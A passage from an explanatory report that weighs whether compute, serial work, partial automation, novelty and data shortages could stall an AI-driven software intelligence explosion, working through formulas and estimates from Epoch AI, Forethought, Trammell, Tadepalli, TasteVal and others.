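The adjustment for compute matters so much because compute and research staff have both grown quickly, but at different rates. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. In natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, the yearly growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1.

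If the extra staff deserve all the credit for the better software, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, and the loop accelerates. But experiments deserve some of it. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute, and they weight the two inputs accordingly:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

If the supply of chips then stays fixed, only labour can grow, and labour has a third of the weight. The number that determines whether progress fizzles or explodes falls to 0.96 × 0.33, or about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates of r, based on counts of published papers, have central values above 1, but dividing these by three puts them below 1 as well.

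This is the most straightforward case for a bottleneck, and it doesn't require a hard ceiling on progress. In this version of the model, extra labour always helps a little, but not enough to keep up with the rising difficulty of new ideas. With a one-third weight on labour, an explosion would require r to be above 3.

The calculation assumes that what a company spends on each input reflects what that input contributes, which is true only in competitive markets. It also assumes that OpenAI learned nothing from outsiders. Ho and Whitfill point out that academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so counting it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. They call both the data and the models flawed.

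### A formula with a ceiling

A stricter version of the objection is that some experiments are indispensable, so that past a certain point more thinking achieves almost nothing. Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity formula. Let L be research labour and K be compute, each measured relative to today's amount, and let Y be the pace of software progress relative to today's:

Y = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

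The weight a measures how much labour matters today, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other.

To find the ceiling, keep compute at K = 1 and let labour grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, the labour term disappears, and the formula leaves:

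Maximum Y = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32. With ρ = −0.4 it is 0.5^(−2.5), about 5.7, and with ρ = −1 it is 2. The table also shows how much of the gain is reached at intermediate points.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
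| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law. With ρ = −1 and K = 1, the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − a) + a/L), where labour's weight, a, corresponds to the share of work that AI accelerates. Values of ρ closer to zero describe research in which people can partly work around the slow share, for instance by thinking harder about which experiment to run.

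Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall. Davidson quotes the argument in his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch admitted that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson takes this to mean that AI software could never progress more than about six times as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers a company ran or how clever they were. He has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

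Davidson calls the weight less important and sets it at 0.5 throughout, but the ceiling depends heavily on it. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4. So even a forecaster who knew ρ exactly would have to find out how much experiments contribute today.

### What four companies' spending shows

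Whitfill also tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, working with Cheryl Wu on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gathered data on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, one per company per year.

The method relies on how companies react to prices. When labour becomes more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee, while one that can't will keep using both in much the same proportions. The elasticity σ measures how strongly companies react.

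Whitfill and Wu first used raw compute as the input and got σ = 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labor would then be easy substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those comparable in size to the company's largest training runs, and estimated σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

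The same spending data can support both answers, depending on how compute is measured. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute while the price of calculation fell a great deal relative to wages, which looks like buyers switching to a cheaper substitute. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is measured in such experiments, companies appear to have been paying more and more for an input they couldn't do without.

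Which description is right matters even more when the number of chips is fixed. Suppose a company's research chips can carry out ten training runs a year, and a new method makes training twice as efficient. If the company can learn what it needs from models of a given ability, it can now do twenty runs, so better software allows more experiments as well as more AI researchers. But if the company always needs to study its largest models, each test still uses as much compute as before, and it can still do only ten. Whitfill and Wu show that in this second case research effort can't grow beyond a limit, and an explosion would require new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

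The data are too weak to show which of the two descriptions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments at each company. It also puts the same series on both sides of the frontier regression, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation. They acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

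The raw-compute estimate is also shaky. When they calculated the price of compute another way, σ fell from above the threshold of 1 to 0.89, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. Using only the years from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.67. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

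### Davidson's reasons for doubt

Davidson thinks the formula is a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over AI research. Economists usually fit it to data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of many thousands. The formula's own results show why extrapolating that far is risky. Doubling labour at fixed compute speeds up research by 1.41 times if ρ is 0 and by 1.38 times if ρ is −0.4, a difference too small for any study of factories to detect reliably. With a million times the labour, the predicted speed-up is 1,000 times if ρ is 0 but only 5.6 times if ρ is −0.4.

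Economic data also measure the effect, over a year or two, of adding workers of about the same quality. Over longer periods, firms invent new ways to use whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of ρ move towards zero. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks. This is speculative, since learning to do research with few experiments might itself take experiments. A stronger argument is that AI researchers could become cleverer as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. These are only guesses, but there is no comparable evidence from factories.

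He also rejects the idea that frontier-sized experiments are the bottleneck. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments of that size were possible, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This counts against the view that labour and frontier experiments are perfect complements, because then the falling number of experiments would have held back progress however many researchers joined the field. It counts less against a milder version in which extra researchers could make up for some of the lost experiments.

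Small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Other improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, need little training compute. Davidson argues that a company would choose whichever route was least limited by compute, so only a bottleneck on every route would stop progress.

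In his last argument, he judges values of ρ by the ceilings they imply on the speed of software progress. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed it up less than tenfold, so he rules out any ρ below −0.3. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own thinking and on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labour. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

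Davidson concludes that compute would probably not matter much until labour had grown by several powers of ten. But in the table, a thousand times the labour makes research 32 times faster at ρ = 0 and only 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2, and both values of ρ are inside his preferred range. His forecast is also more modest than his arguments might suggest. In 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance that AI companies would gain the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute from software alone in less than a year, and he was unsure whether he and Epoch really disagreed about the outcome.

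### Ideas that pay off only on bigger computers

Some past software gains also depended on growing compute, because a new method may help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a method improves efficiency by 1.1 times when researchers discover it and by 4 times after they have scaled up their training runs. Anyone who measures the gain later will attribute the full 4 times to the method, although with a fixed stock of chips it would have improved efficiency by only 1.1 times. Estimates of r that include such gains are too high.

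Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests them at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ calculations, they are 2.5 times as efficient.

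The correction from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, because r is a ratio of growth rates and so depends on the logarithms of these numbers. An estimated r of 1.3 would drop to 1, the border between an explosion and a fizzle. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a modest error can decide the question when the estimates lie this close to the threshold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real numbers.

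### Can better judgement save compute?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) directly tests whether good judgement can replace experiments. It measures how much compute different researchers, human and AI, need to reach the same result. Its eight AI research tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

One AI agent, the Researcher, decides which experiment to run and what to conclude from it but never writes code. Another agent, the Coder, carries out each experiment and reports the result. The Coder is always the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill can't affect the comparison. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also took the Researcher's role under the same limits,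 with at least two on every task. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably better than the experts, but by an uncertain amount. An attempt cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

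In the constant-elasticity formula, a Researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips, so it raises the ceiling by the same factor, from 5.7 to about 13 at ρ = −0.4 and equal weights. More importantly, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. If it kept growing this fast in real AI research, the ceiling would rise just as fast, even with a fixed stock of chips.

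There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over so directly. Models' final scores, regardless of compute, have improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. A researcher's score typically rises quickly and then flattens out, so a slightly better researcher can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. A large saving in compute can therefore come with a small improvement in the discoveries made.

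The tasks also suit AI because each has a clear score that takes minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the human submissions, so the test measures skilled use of known ideas. One chip is also far from the scale of a frontier training run, where the dispute over experiments is hardest to settle.

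Jaffe and Sherburn provide more direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. When they made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, while the total cost of an attempt rose by 53%. The interval around the 1.38 estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain. Still, efficiency rose at each of the four levels of effort they tried, as we would expect if more thinking can replace some experiments.

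Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model. This raised the model's estimated probability that improvements in judgement alone would set off runaway progress from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the trend is the same on thousands of chips as on one.

### More from each training run

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence from much larger models. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) records how well Anthropic's models predict text before their later training. According to a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that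 advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

This weakens the argument that experiments must keep needing more computing power. If the best models no longer need ever larger training runs, the computing power needed for an experiment near frontier scale can stop rising, and better software can reduce it. How much the argument weakens depends on the word "most". In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread on the announcement, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶.

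Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments, for making artificial training data and for training by trial and error. The 10²⁶ figure covers single training runs, whereas K in the formula stands for all the compute researchers use. A company could train each model with the same number of calculations and still need a fast-growing stock of chips to find out how to train the next one.

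### Settling it by experiment

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and propose experiments instead. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they improve the software. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. If they usually do, small experiments can replace large ones. But that check requires a training run at frontier scale, which only a handful of organisations can afford. Tracking a company's overall pace is easier but doesn't isolate the effect of compute. We can't tell from METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, for instance, what would happen if the company stopped adding chips.

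Outsiders can run smaller versions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using every combination of one year's methods and one year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, which suggests that data could be a separate bottleneck. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so they would barely show the benefit of a method that helps only at large scale.

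TasteVal could be adapted to estimate ρ by varying both the compute budget and the amount of thinking on the same tasks. The changes would have to be large, because ten times the thinking would speed up research 3.2-fold if ρ is 0 and 2.4-fold if it is −0.4, a difference well within the error of a test with eight tasks. With a thousand times the thinking, the predicted speedups are 32-fold and 4.9-fold, which are far enough apart for the test to distinguish. A company can run a thousand copies of a model to make this comparison, which was impossible when it would have needed a thousand times as many human researchers.

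## What else could hold back AI research done by AI?

An AI company with plenty of chips could still struggle to speed up its own research. Some work has to happen in sequence, some tasks may still need people, and some skills require data that nobody has collected. All three limits could slow a software intelligence explosion, but people disagree about whether any of them could stop one.

### Work that researchers can't divide

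Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual models of an intelligence explosion leave out an important limit. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

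The usual models do allow for some waste when many researchers work at once. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* calls this the "stepping on toes effect". Suppose that four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At that rate, a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. The returns diminish, but enough researchers can still reach any pace at all, which Trammell finds implausible. He proposes a ceiling instead:

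Usable research effort = the smaller of (effort available) and (effort that people or AI systems can divide and coordinate)

Trammell calls anything that raises that ceiling "parallelization technology." One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Another would be an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If AI makes researchers abundant, the ceiling may matter much more.

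He distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecast holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

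A simple version of the loop shows how much this could matter. Let r be the returns to research, as in the discussion of compute, and let q be the number of times the ceiling doubles whenever software doubles. If the ceiling is the tighter limit, each doubling of software takes this many times as long as the one before:

Time ratio = 2^(1/r − q)

The table uses r = 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's final range.

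| Doublings of the ceiling per doubling of software (q) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | Explosion, as in the usual models |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | Slower explosion |
| 0.5 | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | Progress slows down |

An r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, because the outcome also depends on q, which nobody has measured. For example, an r of 2 isn't enough if q is 0.5 or less.

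### Why extra chips don't shorten the sequence

Training has what Trammell calls serial depth. It adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and each step starts from the values the previous one left. Extra chips can process more examples in each step, but the steps still have to happen one after another. Suppose a run needs 100,000 steps of five seconds each, which takes 5.8 days. If a project needs ten such runs, and researchers have to see each result before planning the next run, it takes 58 days. A company with a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand such projects at once, but each would still take 58 days.

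Trying every possible model at once is infeasible. Trammell imagines a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters. It would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

Thinking is also hard to divide among agents. Suppose 1,000 experiments are worth running and each agent picks one at random. A thousand agents would cover about 632 of the experiments, and ten thousand would cover nearly all of them, so ten times as many agents produce only 1.6 times the results. With a shared list of experiments already taken, the first thousand agents could have covered all 1,000. Real research has no such list, because someone has to think of the experiments first. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics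 more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Some overlap between research projects is worth paying for. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force on how many competing projects to run. He found that parallel projects were most worthwhile in the early, cheaper stages of development, and when the technical advance sought was large. For an AI company, that would favour running many small experiments at once, but not doing the same with full-scale training runs.

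### Faster chips, smarter agents and easier teamwork

Faster chips would shorten each run. If every adjustment took half as long, the ten runs would take 29 days instead of 58. But a software intelligence explosion would happen without new chips, so the saving would have to come from software that makes each adjustment faster or reduces the number needed.

Smarter agents could need fewer runs. One that learns as much from five runs as others do from ten also halves the wait. Trammell accepts that AI systems could improve their research judgement much faster than people can, even if the number of systems doesn't grow. TasteVal supports this with its finding that AI's efficiency with experiments has been doubling every three months. However, when Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into a second forecasting model, the result depended on the assumption that AI directs every experiment and no research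 money goes to people.

AI could also think faster than people. Liang points out that a system 100 times faster could do a year of a person's step-by-step reasoning in a few days. That would shorten the time between experiments but not the experiments themselves.

Copies of an AI system are easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell also expects that they won't leave to found rival companies, and that developers could eventually make them more varied in their thinking than a human team. He concludes that switching from people to AI could raise the ceiling a great deal at once, but that a workforce that keeps growing fast enough could reach the new ceiling too.

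To measure this, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same fixed period, then looking for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. The fixed period matters because a long project also uses up the easy ideas, and researchers could mistake the resulting slowdown for a coordination problem.

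His suggested problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Every record is fully documented, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, so the full paper behind Trammell's article, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a second test that uses the contest's history. If past improvements work independently of one another, researchers could have found them at the same time. If many help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

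METR (2026) has sorted the contest's records by depth and origin. For example, it classes an upgrade to a standard software library as shallow, and the Muon optimizer, a new way to adjust parameters, as originating in the contest. These labels are useful but don't show which improvements depend on which. The contest also doesn't reveal methods that help only at large scale, and contestants can exploit quirks of the benchmark. METR (2026) adds that published examples of AI contributing to such work are biased towards successes.

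### Cheaper AI labour or more capable AI?

The discussion so far assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples but can't reach the top of the tree. More robots would strip the lower branches sooner, but people would still have to pick the rest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this to the loop. In earlier models, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the earlier models were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

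Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. "Efficiency" is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks, so higher efficiency amounts to a larger AI workforce on the same chips. The model treats the tasks as complements. Let L be the human staff, α the share of tasks AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can't exceed this amount:

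Maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Research also can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI. The table applies Tadepalli's full formula at σ = 0.61, the paper's central value. The results are multiples of what the human staff would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 human staffs | Worth 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |
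| 99% | 11 | 959 | About 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, making AI labour a hundred times more plentiful raises research from 4.3 to 5.8. If AI labour stays equal to that of ten staffs, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% gains almost nothing, because the same compute has to cover more tasks. A lasting explosion therefore needs both AI labour and the automated share to grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that similar quantities matter in any field, from cancer drugs to software design: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

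### Is either kind of progress fast enough?

Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in each kind of progress by the yearly growth in research staff, measuring both in natural logarithms. AI software efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year and staff by about 0.86, so the returns on efficiency are about 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli measures capability using data in which METR's time horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, five doublings would leave 1% of that work for people. The resulting returns on capability are 3.45, well above the threshold.

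Both figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, since the share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result.

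Better data on efficiency would therefore help most. Knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates differ widely. One, based on the prices of open models, is that software makes a given result 3.2 times cheaper each year. Another is that improvements that work at any scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given test score would put the returns on efficiency near 3, but that fall includes the effects of cheaper chips and competition between companies.

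The capability estimate may be too optimistic because it uses a task's length as the measure of its difficulty, which implies that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. Choosing the better of two research proposals takes an expert far less than a working week, yet the newest models choose correctly only about half the time. METR also selected its tasks to test AI models, not to represent the work of an AI company's staff. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories by staff time. Those categories would be a better basis for the estimate, but Anthropic has published only totals.

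Several of Tadepalli's other assumptions narrow what the result can show:

- Compute only runs AI researchers. The compute needed for experiments, perhaps the largest bottleneck, is absent.
- Some tasks always remain for people, so the model can't describe fully automated research.
- AI that becomes better than any person at a task counts only as cheaper labour on that task, which leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

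A related simulation, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to rapid growth. In it, fully automating software research, plus 5% of the work in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. But the simulated economy also pays for more research as it grows, so the result doesn't apply to one company with a fixed stock of chips.

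*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the condition in a form that a company could check. It estimates that Anthropic would meet the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised the productivity of its whole research effort by 15%. If staff work accounts for a third of that effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, Amdahl's law implies that AI would have to make staff work about 64% faster. The paper says its 15% estimate rests on highly uncertain inputs.

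### Must people handle everything new?

Liang's "novelty bottleneck" is a stricter limit on what AI can take over. A task in Liang's model is a long series of decisions. In a fixed fraction of them, n, the AI can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also spend some time per decision on checking (v), correcting (c) and dividing up the work (d):

Human effort = (n + v + c + d) × number of decisions

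A task twice as large then takes twice as much human effort, however good the AI is. Better AI can save a great deal of effort by making the sum in brackets smaller, but human effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms reach zero.

Liang simulated four imaginary AI agents on tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. For all four, human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the task. At the same level of novelty, a much more capable agent cut the effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36. As Liang acknowledges, these simulations illustrate the model but don't test it. The program makes a fixed fraction of decisions novel and assigns a fixed amount of effort to each, so effort was almost bound to grow in proportion to task size. A test would have to measure people's effort on real projects of different sizes.

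Liang and Tadepalli differ most over what happens as AI improves. Tadepalli expects the human share to keep shrinking at a steady rate, while Liang expects truly new ideas, such as a new kind of AI architecture, to stay almost entirely novel. Liang also argues that each insight builds on the last, so extra copies of an AI system don't help produce them.

That last step is too strong. In Liang's own model of teams, several people share the novel work, and a task four times as large takes only twice as long. Coordination limits the team, much as in Trammell's model. With Liang's invented numbers, tenfold AI output makes a team of the best size only 1.8 times faster, because its members have so much more work to combine. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is also hard to reconcile with the claim, since thousands of agents worked on one new problem at once and finished within days. A weaker version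 could still be true, given the dispute over where the approach came from: copies may help more with carrying out a new idea than with finding one.

Liang thinks AI that learns during a task is the development most likely to invalidate the model. If each decision taught the system something about the next, the novel fraction would fall as the work went on, and the effort of specifying what people want could grow only logarithmically with the task's size.

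### Running out of good examples

Whether AI can learn new skills quickly depends partly on data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity:** too little data of a kind the company already has.
- **Quality:** too few examples of the same skills done better.
- **Coverage:** no examples of a skill at all.

Each of these obstacles could matter while AI is learning to do AI research, during the software intelligence explosion, or afterwards, as AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

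A lack of suitable data could considerably delay the start of AI research done by AI. Larger training runs already help less than they would with more and better data. Gaps in what the data covers may be a bigger problem, since companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. If skills that AI learns by trial and error continue to transfer poorly to other tasks, a company might have to build practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

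Forethought expects the quantity of training data to cause little trouble once an intelligence explosion is under way, because better software can reach the same ability with less data. The data's coverage is a problem, because today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most of them, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and AI may be worse than human researchers at using its own invention. AI could write the missing material itself, but that takes extra compute, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

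The quality of training data also gets harder to improve. AI companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work and build practice tasks from software that people wrote. Neither method can supply examples better than the best human work. Beyond that level, AI has to make its own examples, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result.

Forethought argues that both problems slow every step by about the same proportion, so they don't stop the steps from getting shorter. If every doubling in Eth and Davidson's accelerating example took 50% longer, each would still take three quarters as long as the one before, and the total would rise from eight months to twelve. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

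The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If each new technique were harder to learn from scratch than the last, so that the handicap grew by a third at every step, that growth would exactly cancel the acceleration in this example. Forethought suggests the handicap would instead shrink, because AI would eventually learn to master new techniques without a large body of human writing. That prediction depends on learning methods that nobody has built yet.

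### Practice in the real world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that an AI company could reach general superintelligence inside a data centre, even if AI did all its research. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that practising most things requires interacting with the world, which is slow and expensive.

The internet holds an enormous record of programming work because programs are text, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Making an AI learn a thousand times more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.

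Reed thinks simulations don't solve this, because the AI can't tell whether a simulation is right without access to the real task. Even in programming, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on one standard test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a product that no one has offered them.

Forethought agrees with much of this, including that trained models transfer badly from one subject to another and that AI would need real data to learn most jobs. It disagrees about a few premises.

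One question is whether a learning method can transfer even when the skills it produces don't. Forethought's best example is AlphaZero, whose skill at chess is useless for Go, though the same learning method masters both. Similarly, the Transformer was first used for text but also works for images and sound. Reed replies that researchers can't perfect a general learning method without testing it on varied real problems. The Transformer supports both sides a little, since the design did transfer, but researchers found that out by training it on real images.

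They also disagree about how much real data an efficient learner would need and how soon a company could get it. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in a job could record their screens and surroundings for four months, giving AI about 300 years of experience. It expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although it admits firms may refuse to share their data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed says months of such recordings would only be a start, because the first attempt to use them would fail and people would have to learn how to use this new kind of data.

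In the same article, Reed extends the argument to AI research, which includes running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects. Forethought considers this the easiest work for an AI company to learn from, since the company can watch its own AI researchers fail and build training tasks in response. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such tasks for AI developers, says progress still depends heavily on scarce human experts.

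Forethought's argument is more convincing for research that gives quick, reliable results inside the company, while Reed's is more convincing for work whose success appears only after years, such as running a business. Forethought's own plan would test whether a learning method transfers to unrelated work. A company would develop the method on programming and mathematics, then measure how much data it needs to learn something different, such as specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. If that amount fell sharply for tasks that played no part in designing the method, Reed's case would be much weaker for any job where examples exist.

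## How much has AI sped up AI development so far?

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because researchers measure AI's effect on AI development in several ways, and a large gain on one measure can be a small one on another.

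| What researchers measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a coding task, with and without AI | Whether AI caused the difference | Tasks people won't do without AI, and work other than coding |
| Amount of code produced | How much working habits have changed | Whether the extra code is useful |
| Employees' estimates of their own gain | The effect on a whole job | How far off the estimates are |
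| Growth in the ability of a company's models | The pace of the whole company | How much of that pace AI caused |

### Trials with individual developers

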